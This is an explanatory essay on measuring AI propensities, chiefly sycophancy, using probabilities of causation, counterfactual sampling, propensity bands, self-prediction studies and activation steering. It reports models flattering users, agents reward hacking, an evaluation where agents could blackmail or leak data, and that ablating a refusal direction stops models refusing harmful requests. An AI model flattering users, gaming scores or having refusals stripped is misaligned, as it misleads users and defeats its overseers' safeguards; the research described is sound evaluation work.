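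In the 1950s Karl Popper proposed that a single event can have its own probability, which comes from the conditions that produce the event. He imagined a long series of throws of a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, with a few throws of a fair die mixed in. Sixes come up in about a quarter of the whole series, but each fair throw has a one in six chance of a six. Popper called these probabilities "propensities". Evaluators use that word for a model's general tendency, so "single-case chance" is a clearer name for what he meant.

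This does not quite solve the problem, because someone still has to specify which conditions count. Nobody can list everything that affects a driver's chance of crashing tomorrow.

A language model's weights, the text so far and the sampling settings fix the probability of every next token, and anyone who has the weights and can run them can read off those probabilities. If a poet asks the model about her work, her age and mood affect the chance of flattery only if they affect what she types. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes a language model as a family of probability distributions, one for each prompt, and treats a change of temperature as effectively a change of model. Evaluators have to estimate the chance of flattery from samples only when replies are longer than a word or so.

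The list may be slightly incomplete, given the hardware rounding differences that Larsen suspected. But few events outside physics laboratories have probabilities this easy to find.

### Why this word and not another

Some philosophers object that a theory of chances explains only the chances. The shape of a coin can explain why it lands heads half the time, but not why it landed heads on this toss. The objection is strongest when we ask why one thing happened rather than another. If the poet asks why the model flattered her *rather than* criticising the poem, the 60% probability can't explain it, because the weights, the message and the probabilities would all have been the same if the model had criticised the poem. David Lewis thought we can explain a chance event by describing its causes, but can never explain why a chance process had one result rather than another.

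Language models complicate this because their sampling usually isn't strictly random. As Beckers explains, almost all computers are deterministic, so the software uses a formula that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value such as the time of day. One common method divides a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the generated number.

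In the earlier example, "promising" had a probability of 60%, "superb" 20% and "uneven" 20%. In that order, "promising" covers 0 to 0.6, "superb" covers 0.6 to 0.8, and "uneven" covers the rest. If the formula produced 0.73, that number explains why the model wrote "superb" rather than "promising". The explanation is complete but useless, because the same 0.73 would have produced "uneven" if the vocabulary had listed "uneven" before "superb".

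The deterministic formula is also a problem for Railton's account, which applies only to objective chances that express physical propensities. Strictly speaking, once the computer had its starting value, the chance of "superb" was 100%. Beckers recommends ignoring this determinism. If the clock sets the starting value, the model's answer to a different prompt could depend on whether it was Tuesday or Wednesday, which is not what anyone asking about the model wants to know. Computer scientists usually also treat the random numbers in programs as truly random. This idealisation is sensible, and the poet's 60% counts as a single-case chance only if we accept it.

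Other contrasts are easier to explain. If a friend sent the model the same poem without comment and got honest criticism, the poet may ask why the model treated them differently. The opinion she gave with the poem is an obvious possible cause, though the difference might also have been due to chance.

### How likely it is that her opinion made the difference

Epidemiologists and courts often have to decide whether a known risk factor caused one person's illness. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without some factor, given that both occurred. For the poet, this is the probability that the model would not have flattered her if she had not stated her opinion.

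Let $b$ be the probability that the model would flatter her both with the opinion and without it. The chance that it flatters her only with the opinion is then $0.6 - b$, and the probability of necessity is

$$PN = \frac{0.6 - b}{0.6}$$

The value of $b$ can't exceed 0.2, the chance of flattery without the opinion, and it could be as low as 0. The probability of necessity therefore lies between $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$ and 1. Tian and Pearl give the general result for a chance $p$ with the factor and $q$ without it:

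$$\frac{\max(0,\; p-q)}{p} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p,\; 1-q)}{p}$$

To get a single value, we have to assume something about how the random draw behind her reply relates to the draw that would have occurred without the opinion. Suppose one number between 0 and 1 decides whether a reply is flattering.

If the same number would have come up whether or not she stated her opinion, the model might flatter her when the number is below 0.6 with the opinion and below 0.2 without it. The model did flatter her, so the number was below 0.6. In a third of those cases it was also below 0.2, and the model would have flattered her without the opinion. The probability of necessity is therefore 2/3. This calculation assumes monotonicity, which means that stating an opinion never prevents flattery.

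If a new, independent number would have been drawn, the chance of flattery without the opinion would have been 20% regardless of the first draw, so the probability of necessity is 0.8.

The model might instead flatter her on draws below 0.6 with the opinion and on draws above 0.8 without it. No draw leads to flattery in both cases, so the probability of necessity is 1.

| Out of 100 draws | Same draw, monotonic | Independent draws | Opposed draws |
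|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery either way | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Flattery only with the opinion | 40 | 48 | 60 |
| Flattery only without it | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| No flattery either way | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| Probability of necessity | 2/3 | 0.8 | 1 |

In every column, the model flatters in 60 draws when the message includes the opinion and in 20 when it doesn't. More samples can't show which column is right, because each sample shows only what the model said to one version of the message, not what it would have said to the other on the same occasion. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation from combined experimental and observational data* (2026) makes the general point that neither experiments nor observation can reveal how the two possible outcomes are jointly distributed.

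Ordinary software could produce opposed draws. Suppose the model has to give a one-word verdict. With the opinion, it says "superb" 60% of the time and "uneven" 40%. Without it, it says "wonderful" 20% of the time and "uneven" 80%. If the vocabulary lists the words in the order "superb", "uneven", "wonderful", and the software reuses the same random number, every draw that produced "superb" would have produced "uneven" without the opinion, so the probability of necessity is 1. If "wonderful" comes before "uneven" in the list, the probability is 2/3, even though the model's attitude to poets is the same.

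Often the uncertainty won't matter. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk, which guarantees a probability of necessity above one half when there is no confounding. The poet's opinion tripled the risk, so it probably made the difference. But if the two rates had been 60% and 50%, the probability of necessity could have been anywhere from 1/6 to 5/6.

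### Logs, averages and exact prompts

The calculation also assumes that the evaluators removed the opinion themselves. If the 60% and 20% came from logs of real conversations, people who praise their own poems might send poems that draw more flattery even without the praise. Suppose half of all users state an opinion, and the evaluators delete the opinions from all messages and find flattery in 25% of the replies. The users who never stated an opinion have a rate of 20%, so those who did must have a rate of 30% after their opinions are deleted. The lowest possible probability of necessity for them falls from 2/3 to $(0.6 - 0.3)/0.6 = 1/2$.

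When a rate is an average over many messages, dividing the messages into groups can narrow the limits on the probability that the opinion made the difference. *Bottleneck strata* describes a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which Kuroki and Cai divided the patients into groups and averaged the results. This lowered the upper limit on the probability that treatment was both necessary and sufficient for the outcome from 0.237 to 0.168. With language models, evaluators can treat each poem as its own group. If the model always or never flatters on a given prompt, like Model B earlier, running each poem with and without the opinion shows where the opinion made the difference. But if the 60% and 20% are the chances for one exact message, only the random draw is left, and evaluators can't divide that into groups.

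In *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, González and Nori (2024) used the probability of necessity to test whether language models reason correctly about questions such as whether a number is divisible by 6. They assumed monotonicity, which is safe there because making a number divisible by 3 can't stop it being divisible by 6. The assumption is less safe for flattery, because on some draws a poet's enthusiasm might prompt a model to warn her against overconfidence.

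### A new sample or the same draw

Beckers proposes finding out what a model would have said to a different prompt by sending it that prompt and treating the new sample as the counterfactual output. On this approach, the actual output is evidence only about how the draw went for the actual prompt, so the poet's chance of flattery without her opinion stays at 20%, and the probability of necessity is 0.8. Anyone with access to a model can use this method, including users of commercial models whose sampling software is secret.

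Other papers work in much the same way. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) looks for the cause of an agent's failure by resampling one of its steps many times and checking how often the run still fails. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes training models to report which information influenced an answer, using labels that come from the models' counterfactual answers. One of its instructions tells a model to name information only if the answer would change without it. But when an answer is sampled, whether it would change depends partly on chance.

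The alternative is to keep the luck fixed. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, wanted to know whether a patient who died under one treatment policy would have lived under another. They gave every possible outcome its own random number $u_i$, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and chose the outcome with the largest total:

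$$\text{outcome} = \arg\max_i\,(\log p_i + u_i)$$

This produces each outcome with exactly its probability $p_i$, so its results are indistinguishable from those of ordinary sampling. To find out what would have happened under the other policy, they changed the probabilities and kept the random numbers. The method has a property they call counterfactual stability, which means that the result changes to another outcome only if the ratio of new to old probability is higher for that outcome than for the original one.

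For a single choice between two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, so the method gives the poet 2/3. But in the example with "superb", "uneven" and "wonderful", it gives 8/11, or about 73%. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't test their assumption.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) applied the method to text by saving the state of the random number generator at each token. In one test, Llama 3 wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but loses her crew and family. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue with the same random numbers. The continuation matched the original for one sentence and the start of the next, then diverged and ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. With new random numbers, the story diverged after only a few tokens. So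 even reusing the random numbers doesn't keep a long reply close to the original, because each changed word alters the probabilities of the words after it.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to generate a counterfactual version of a text when the random numbers used to produce it weren't saved. The method draws new numbers from among those that would have produced exactly that text, then reuses them with an altered model. A researcher could test whether a model's sycophancy, rather than the user's opinion, was responsible for a reply by reducing the sycophancy and keeping the same draws. However, when the team edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, only 54.6% of the counterfactual sentences did so, and one of them also changed the museum's founding date from 1308 to 1108 and credited a pope. An edit meant to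 remove flattery might also change a reply for irrelevant reasons.

Beckers regards counterfactual stability as a bias that suits only some purposes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) also points out that stability favours the original output. In the poet's case, with a yes-or-no choice, it raises the chance that she would have been flattered anyway from 20% to 33%. Beckers adds that the Gumbel method introduces further biases that stability doesn't require. In one example with three outcomes, the method moves a probability from 0.6 to 0.65, though nothing about the observed output justifies the change.

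But new samples also cause a problem when the aim is to assign blame. Suppose the poet had added a second space after a full stop, and this made no difference to any probability. A new sample without the space would be honest 40% of the time, so the space gets a 40% probability of necessity. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser is credited with a similar puzzle. Somebody declines to bet on a random coin toss, and the coin lands heads. It seems natural to say that they would have won if they had bet on heads, because placing a bet shouldn't cause a new toss. In Beckers's own example, a number is drawn uniformly from 1,000, and the prompt doesn't affect the draw. On his account, changing the prompt would still almost certainly have changed the number.

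Evaluators can allow for this by comparing the effect of a meaningful edit to the prompt with the effect of a harmless one. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends this comparison for a related reason, which is that models may react to any change in a prompt. For the poet, new samples give 80% for her opinion and 40% for the extra space, and the difference is more informative than the 80% alone.

A new sample is the right way for her to find out what would happen if she sent the poem again without her opinion. But if she wants to know whether her opinion caused the reply she received, the evaluators can defend only a range of probabilities, from 2/3 to 1. Any single figure in that range depends partly on an assumption about the sampler.

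### What models of this kind do

Van Rooij and Schulz (2021), in *Natural kinds and dispositions*, analyse "this drop is flammable" as a claim about a kind. They take it to mean that the drop is kerosene and that kerosene has a relatively high causal power to burn. Similarly, the friend who says "it flattered you because it's sycophantic" might mean that the reply came from a certain kind of model and that models of this kind flatter users, rather than anything about the user's message.

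They measure causal power as the probability that something of another kind, which doesn't show the behaviour, would have shown it if it had belonged to this kind. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of sufficiency. If $m$ is the behaviour and $k$ the kind, and if monotonicity holds and nothing else confuses the comparison, it equals

$$\frac{P(m \mid k) - P(m \mid \text{not } k)}{1 - P(m \mid \text{not } k)}$$

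For a model that flatters 30% of the time, compared with a blunter one that flatters 10% of the time, the probability of sufficiency is $0.2/0.9$, or about 22%. So in roughly two of every nine cases where the blunter model was honest, the first model would have flattered the user. Explaining flattery that a user has already received requires the probability of necessity instead. This is the probability that the flattery would not have happened if the blunter model had answered, and it is at least $0.2/0.3 = 2/3$.

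This reading explains how "it flatters people" can be true of a model that is honest 70% of the time. Van Rooij and Schulz point out that "lions have manes" is true even though fewer than half of lions have them, because manes are much more common among lions than among other animals. But this reading also implies, like Borsboom's comparison of traits with places in a race, that a model could stop being sycophantic merely because its competitors had changed.

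van Rooij and Schulz say that their analysis works best for kinds whose members are very alike, such as kerosene, and less well for dogs, since a St Bernard can be dangerous even if most aren't. Copies of one set of weights are as alike as anything could be, so evidence from one copy applies to the others. The messages they receive vary much more. van Rooij and Schulz considered attaching causal power to the condition rather than the kind, which for the poet would mean the power of her opinion to turn an honest reply into a flattering one. Under monotonicity that is $(0.6 - 0.2)/(1 - 0.2)$, or 50%. They decided against it, partly because some dispositions have no particular trigger and partly because they wanted the causal link to run from the kind to the behaviour. For choosing between models, the comparison of kinds is the useful one, but a poet who is deciding what to leave out of her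 next message needs the comparison they rejected.

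## Whether measured propensities predict behaviour on new tasks

The evaluators could estimate the second poet's chance of being flattered by resending her exact message to the model. They can't do this for a message that hasn't been written yet or a situation too dangerous to stage, so they have to forecast from the model's behaviour on other tasks. These forecasts can be badly wrong. For example, pre-release tests did not predict the cybersecurity incidents of 2026.

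Forecasts can also help us judge whether a propensity evaluation explains behaviour. If sycophancy is a lasting property of a model, a score from one kind of task should predict the model's behaviour on another. Using half of a test to predict results on the other half is a weaker check, because both halves have the same authors and format.

### A band for each question

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model for predicting behaviour on new tasks from measured propensities. It is based on the idea that more ability should never make an AI model worse at a task, but too much of a propensity such as caution can be as bad as too little. For example, someone might have to choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5),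 but a very cautious person would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500.

They therefore give each question a band of propensity levels, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, within which a model is likely to choose correctly. Their risk scale runs from about −3 (extremely risk-seeking) to +3 (extremely cautious), and the question about the gambles has a band from −3 to 1. The band is wider when the wrong choice is much worse than the right one. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads a model to the wrong pot, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

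Let $\theta$ be the model's propensity, and let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The probability of success is

$$P = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\;\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad r = \frac{b_u - b_l}{2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

The left factor in the numerator is small when the propensity lies below the band, and the right factor is small when it lies above. Dividing by $\sigma(a'r)^2$ makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band, however narrow the band is. The parameter $a$ sets how sharply the probability of success falls at the edges. The adjusted $a'$ makes the fall sharper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability close to one half at each edge.

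For the gambles, with $a = 1$, the half-width $r$ is 2, so $a' = e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ and the denominator is about 0.93. A model at $\theta = -1$, in the middle of the band, also has a numerator of 0.93, so its probability of success is 1.00. At the upper edge, where $\theta = 1$, the numerator is roughly $0.999 \times 0.5$, so the probability is 0.54. At $\theta = 2$ the numerator drops to 0.16 and the probability to 0.17. A model one level too cautious for this question would therefore usually get it wrong.

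The researchers estimate a model's propensity by giving it many questions and picking the $\theta$ that makes its pattern of successes and failures most probable. GPT-4.1 assigns the bands by applying a written rubric to each question, without access to the tested models' answers. This avoids the circularity that Voudouris and colleagues criticised in item response theory, where a question's difficulty comes only from the results.

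### Telling models to be cautious or reckless

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models, from small open ones with 3 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They measured risk aversion, extraversion, an artificial preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). For each propensity they generated about 350 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that a wrong answer would usually reflect bias rather than lack of ability. Each model answered under seven system prompts, ranging from an absolute preference in one direction to an absolute preference in the other, and once with no system prompt.

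The measured level usually followed the prompt. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the prompted and measured levels was at least 0.90. Eight of the eleven exceptions involved extraversion, and some of the eleven may be failures of measurement. The lowest correlation was 0.12, for NVIDIA's Nemotron. The paper describes Nemotron as resisting the prompts, but the detailed results suggest that a single prompt explains most of the shortfall. Under the prompt for extreme introversion, Nemotron's measured level was +2.74, near the extraverted end, and without that prompt the correlation would be about 0.90. GPT-4o (correlation 0.60) and Gemma 3 (0.62) also had unreliable estimates under the extreme introversion prompt, with a standard error of 1.96, so those estimates barely placed them on the scale.

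The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the prompts more or less specified what the models should choose. Under the prompt for strong caution, for example, the model was to take the safer option unless the risky one was worth more than twice as much on average, so a model that followed instructions would score high on caution. The result shows that the scale detects a change in propensity when a prompt produces one, but not that a model has a steady propensity of its own.

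The results for Llama 3.2 cast doubt on that. With no system prompt, the model scored −2.79, which is strongly risk-seeking. With a prompt telling it to have no systematic preference about risk, it scored +1.33, which is well into the cautious range. The size of the change is uncertain because the formula fitted the model's answers poorly under the neutral prompt. Still, a company that measured this model with one harmless-looking prompt and deployed it with another could be badly misled.

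### Predicting right and wrong answers

The next experiment used 360 different questions, each with a passage. Half the passages did not contain the answer, and the correct response was to say so. An ultracrepidarian model would make up an answer, whereas a diffident one might decline to answer even when the passage contained it. The researchers trained programs called assessors to predict which questions a model would get right. Every assessor received 18 labels describing the abilities a question demanded, and some also received the question's propensity bands.

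They scored the assessors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that an assessor gave a better chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1.

| Prompted ultracrepidarianism | Ability labels only | Plus ultracrepidarianism band | Plus all four bands |
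|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| +2 | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

The relevant band added a little under 0.02 on average and helped in 18 of the 27 combinations of model and prompt that the paper lists separately. The other three bands added almost nothing more, and for the diffident models they cancelled most of the gain.

The researchers then tried six benchmarks not designed with propensities in mind, including civil service and law school admission tests. When an assessor had trained on other questions from all six, the propensity bands raised AUROC by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.38$). When it predicted results on a benchmark left out of its training, the gain was 0.019 ($p = 0.0068$), and ten of the twelve models showed an improvement. This gain means the assessor correctly orders about 19 more pairs in every 1,000.

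The larger gain came on unseen benchmarks, which is encouraging because forecasts are most useful there. But the $p$-value assumes that the twelve models are independent evidence, and they all answered the same questions with the same labels. Bands that happened to suit these six benchmarks would have improved the forecasts for all twelve models.

### Whose propensity did the predicting?

In these experiments, the assessors' only inputs were labels on the questions, so their predictions did not use the models' measured propensities, $\theta$. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on held-out tasks, and a later paper from an overlapping team describes the assessors as using "estimated propensities".

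An assessor learns something resembling a response curve for a particular model, because it trains on that model's record of right and wrong answers. The results therefore support the claim that the bands pick out features of questions that matter, but they provide little evidence about whether a number measured on one test describes a model well enough to predict its behaviour on another.

The direct test would be easy to run. An evaluator could take a model that measured +2 for caution on the multiple-choice questions, use the formula to predict its success on new questions from that score and each question's band, and compare the predictions with the actual results. By the formula, this model should fail about 83% of new questions with a band from −3 to 1. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that their method allows such predictions, but they don't report testing them.

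This affects which explanations the experiment can support. Suppose a model invents an answer that isn't in the passage. The band supports saying that ultracrepidarian models go wrong on that question. To say that this model went wrong because *it* is ultracrepidarian, we would need to know that models with higher scores on the first test failed more often on similar questions.

### Twenty-eight propensities

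In October, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released rubrics and questions for 28 propensities in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. They took the propensities, which range from temporal discounting (preferring rewards sooner) to Machiavellianism, from research on humans. The list includes agreeableness and conformity but not sycophancy.

GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 questions, each with an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then chose a band for each question without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of questions and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%. Exact agreement varied a lot by trait, with 62% for cooperativeness and 6% for psychopathy.

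An error of one level in where a band ends can change the prediction considerably. In the gambling example, a model at +2 had a 17% chance of success when the band ended at 1. If the band ended at 2, the same formula would give it 52%. Such errors would partly average out over hundreds of questions if they were random, but Romero and colleagues found that the rater consistently made the shortest bands too long and the longest too short.

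The team stresses that the comparison tests only whether the materials are consistent with one another. Language models used the same rubrics to write the questions and to rate them, so there is no independent standard for the right band. The paper doesn't estimate the propensities of any AI system, and others will have to test whether the 28 scales predict anything.

### Mischel's challenge

Psychologists long argued about the same problem in people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that traits were much worse at predicting behaviour than most of his colleagues assumed. The correlation between a trait score from a questionnaire and what people did in another setting was typically only 0.2 to 0.3. Situationists, who took the argument furthest, concluded that circumstances explain conduct and that character explains rather little of it.

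Some of the evidence concerns circumstances that shouldn't matter. In one experiment, pleasant smells in a shopping mall made people more helpful. In another, the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on language models in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, each set split equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant, and placed them before questions from existing tests of moral judgment. In one pleasant story, someone makes breakfast and reads the newspaper. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man at a railway station grabs the reader's sleeve. The moral question that followed had nothing to do with the story.

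The team tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models. In the first two rows of the table, the model chooses between two actions in 687 clear-cut cases, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. In the last two, it judges other people's conduct in 500 everyday situations. The figures are average probabilities calculated from the models' token probabilities.

| | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
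|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B chooses the moral action | 96% | 74% | 75% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 chooses the moral action | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 4B calls the conduct wrong | 51% | 34% | 47% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 calls the conduct wrong | 55% | 47% | 61% | 87% |

Most of Llama's 30-point drop after unpleasant stories came from adding any text at all, since neutral stories, such as one about brushing one's hair, lowered its rate by 21 points on average. GPT-4.1's answers hardly changed when the right action was obvious, but an unpleasant story raised its rate of condemning others by more than 30 points. Measuring its harshness without a story would therefore have badly underestimated how harshly it would judge people after a story about a bad experience at the station.

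Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger in two of them. In a third set of questions, 250 long posts from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the stories still changed the verdicts but in no consistent direction. Shaw and colleagues caution that their models were mostly small and that GPT-4.1's judgments usually shifted less than the others'. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, so the numbers shouldn't be assumed to hold for current systems. Still, the experiment shows that a moral judgment score can depend heavily on material that no evaluator would think to record.

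### What models say about themselves

Mischel's complaint was largely about questionnaires, which researchers often give to language models too. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers match their behaviour. They gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questionnaires on personality and self-control, as well as tasks adapted from psychology, such as a card game that rewards and punishes risk. In the sycophancy task, each model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again after a user's conflicting opinion, and the researchers recorded whether the model changed its answer.

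About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest models did better, with 68% of links in the predicted direction for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model, though only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues then instructed the models to be agreeable. This made the models' self-descriptions on a questionnaire far more agreeable but barely changed their sycophancy. The effect on sycophancy was between −0.05 and 0.32, depending on how the instruction was worded, while the effect on the questionnaire answers was about 4 on the same kind of scale. By contrast, the graded prompts of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues changed choices very effectively, probably because they included a rule for making the choice,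 whereas a model given a list of agreeable adjectives has to infer what an agreeable character would do about a moral dilemma.

The study is stronger evidence against questionnaires than against propensities. The team measured success against correlations found in humans, but a model could have a stable tendency to flatter that is unrelated to whether it calls itself agreeable. The team also looked for links within each model, across repeated runs of the same weights. Differences between those runs may be mostly noise, which would have left the questionnaire little to predict.

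Even a steady questionnaire score may reflect the format. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with large samples of people. Personality tests usually include some items that point the other way, so that an anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Among people, average agreement with the two kinds of item had a correlation of −0.82. Among models it was +0.68, because some models tended to pick high numbers whatever the item said and others tended to pick low ones. If $\rho$ is this correlation, the share of the differences due to such habits is

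$$\frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

For anxiety, that figure was 9% among people and 84% among models. Across all five personality traits, it ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. The bias was smaller in the most capable models but didn't disappear. Meyer and colleagues found the same problem in tasks where models choose between gambles, since a model that tends to pick option B will seem willing to take risks if B is usually the risky option.

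A model that favours option B on one test will favour it on the next test with the same layout, so its "risk" score on the first will closely predict its score on the second. Agreement between two tests is therefore evidence of a propensity only if the tests differ in the features, such as layout, that could produce the agreement by themselves. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that models have coherent and fairly stable profiles. This may be true, but the paper acknowledges that nobody has checked those profiles against behaviour outside the tests.

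### Traits that change with the situation

The debate about people ended in something of a compromise. Some critics replied to the situationists that their experiments were weak. Others replied, in an argument Shaw and colleagues also discuss, that real virtue is a rare skill, so experiments on ordinary people show only that few of them have it. The most useful reply for AI evaluation was that a trait can be a stable pattern of responses to situations.

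According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed in 1995 that people's behaviour varies systematically from one situation to another. One child might lash out when teased by other children but behave well when scolded by an adult, and another might do the reverse. Both could have the same number of outbursts in a year, yet a teacher who knew them would make quite different predictions about each. In 2001 William Fleeson described a trait as a person's characteristic spread of behaviour. He found that differences between people typically account for only 20–40% of the variation in trait-related behaviour, so most of the variation occurs within the same person from one time to the next.

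*Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes the compromise as an equation:

$$Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the behaviour, $\tau$ is a stable level, $s(X)$ is the response to the situation and $\varepsilon$ is noise. For Model D from earlier, which flattered users more when they had more at stake, $\tau$ would be its 30% average, which is all its score measures. The response $s(X)$ would range from −28 points at the lowest stakes to +50 at the highest, and $\varepsilon$ would come from random sampling.

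On this view, Shaw and colleagues' results show that GPT-4.1 has a propensity to condemn people and that unpleasant stories affect it, which is odd but can be measured. Part of the pattern is also predictable, since all four models called conduct wrong more often after such stories.

However, a defender can give this reply after any failed forecast, by adding the feature that spoiled the forecast to $s(X)$ and saying that the trait was stable all along. To be more than a summary of what the model has done so far, the curve has to predict behaviour in situations that were not used to draw it.

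### A test of the pattern

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) come closest to testing whether measured propensities predict behaviour on new tasks. They mainly studied whether models can predict their own behaviour, but they also compared self-prediction with several other methods. They used nine evaluations and twelve model setups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning. Each evaluation covered a range of conditions. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, across different academic subjects. A good prediction method would identify the subjects in which the model gave way most.

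| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model's statement about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's behaviour in newly written, similar scenarios | 0.14 |
| The model's forecast about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' average behaviour in the same conditions | 0.53 |

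The result in the second row is discouraging. The researchers retested the same model on new scenarios, which a language model wrote from a description of each condition. The model's behaviour in these scenarios barely predicted which conditions would produce its worst behaviour in the original test. Other models' behaviour in the original conditions was a much better predictor.

These correlations concern how conditions rank within one model, so they don't show whether one model flatters more than another overall. A model could keep its 30% average in both sets of scenarios but flatter on completely different subjects in each. The new scenarios may also have been poor copies of the originals. They worked fairly well on one evaluation, in which AI agents could blackmail people or leak information, with a correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.30 for the other models' average.

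How much the models had in common also depended on the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 10% of the reliable variation across conditions was specific to the model in tests of reward hacking (cheating a task's scoring), and as much as 97% in tests of whether customer service agents follow company policy. They present these figures as upper limits that depend on which models are compared.

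For reward hacking, then, whether a model cheats depends mostly on the task. If a coding agent cheats on a task where nearly every model cheats, it is true that the agent has a propensity to cheat, but the most informative fact is about the task. If it cheats where other models don't, the explanation has to include something about the agent's model.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when evaluators can't measure a model directly, they can use measurements of a similar model. This is sensible for forecasting, but the forecast then uses no measurements of the model it is about, so its success can't be evidence that a propensity measured in that model explains the model's behaviour.

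## Whether one internal state stands behind a propensity

A behavioural test can show that a model flatters both poets and people with business plans, but not whether the two kinds of flattery have the same source. Anyone with the model's weights can look inside it to investigate. If one internal state produced every output a sycophancy score counts, the score would point to a common cause, and the identity theorist would have the narrow feature the theory needs. If several unrelated states produced them, "sycophantic" would merely be a label for outputs that look alike.

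### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often several dozen. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, and each layer updates the list using information from earlier tokens. Researchers call these numbers activations. The final list determines the probabilities for the next token.

To look for flattery in the activations, researchers can record them for many flattering replies and many honest ones, average each group and subtract:

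$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{flattering}} - \bar{h}_{\text{honest}}$$

The result, $w$, is a direction. Suppose each list had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) in flattering replies and (1, 2) in honest ones. The direction would be (4, 0), because only the first number differs.

Researchers can then measure how far a new reply's activations lie along the direction, or steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it writes, so that $h' = h + \alpha w$. In the example, adding half of $w$ turns (3, 2) into (5, 2), a typical list for flattery. Removing the direction from (3, 2) leaves (0, 2). Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

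Activations exist only while the model is processing text, so a state of this kind comes and goes. The lasting part of the propensity would be whatever in the weights makes the model enter that state when somebody shares a poem.

Experiments with directions can support three claims that are easy to confuse. If adding a direction makes the model flatter people, the direction *can produce* flattery. If readings along the direction are higher in ordinary flattering replies than in honest ones, it is *normally active* during flattery. If a particular flattering reply would not have occurred without the direction, it was *needed for this output*. The first two claims don't establish the third, because a reply can have a different cause even when the direction is able to produce flattery, and the direction can be active during flattery without causing it.

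### One refusal direction or several

Early evidence suggested that a single internal state underlies refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that removing one direction from the activations of open chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found regions in which every direction controls refusal, with up to five dimensions in the models it tested. The original direction was therefore one of many that would have worked.

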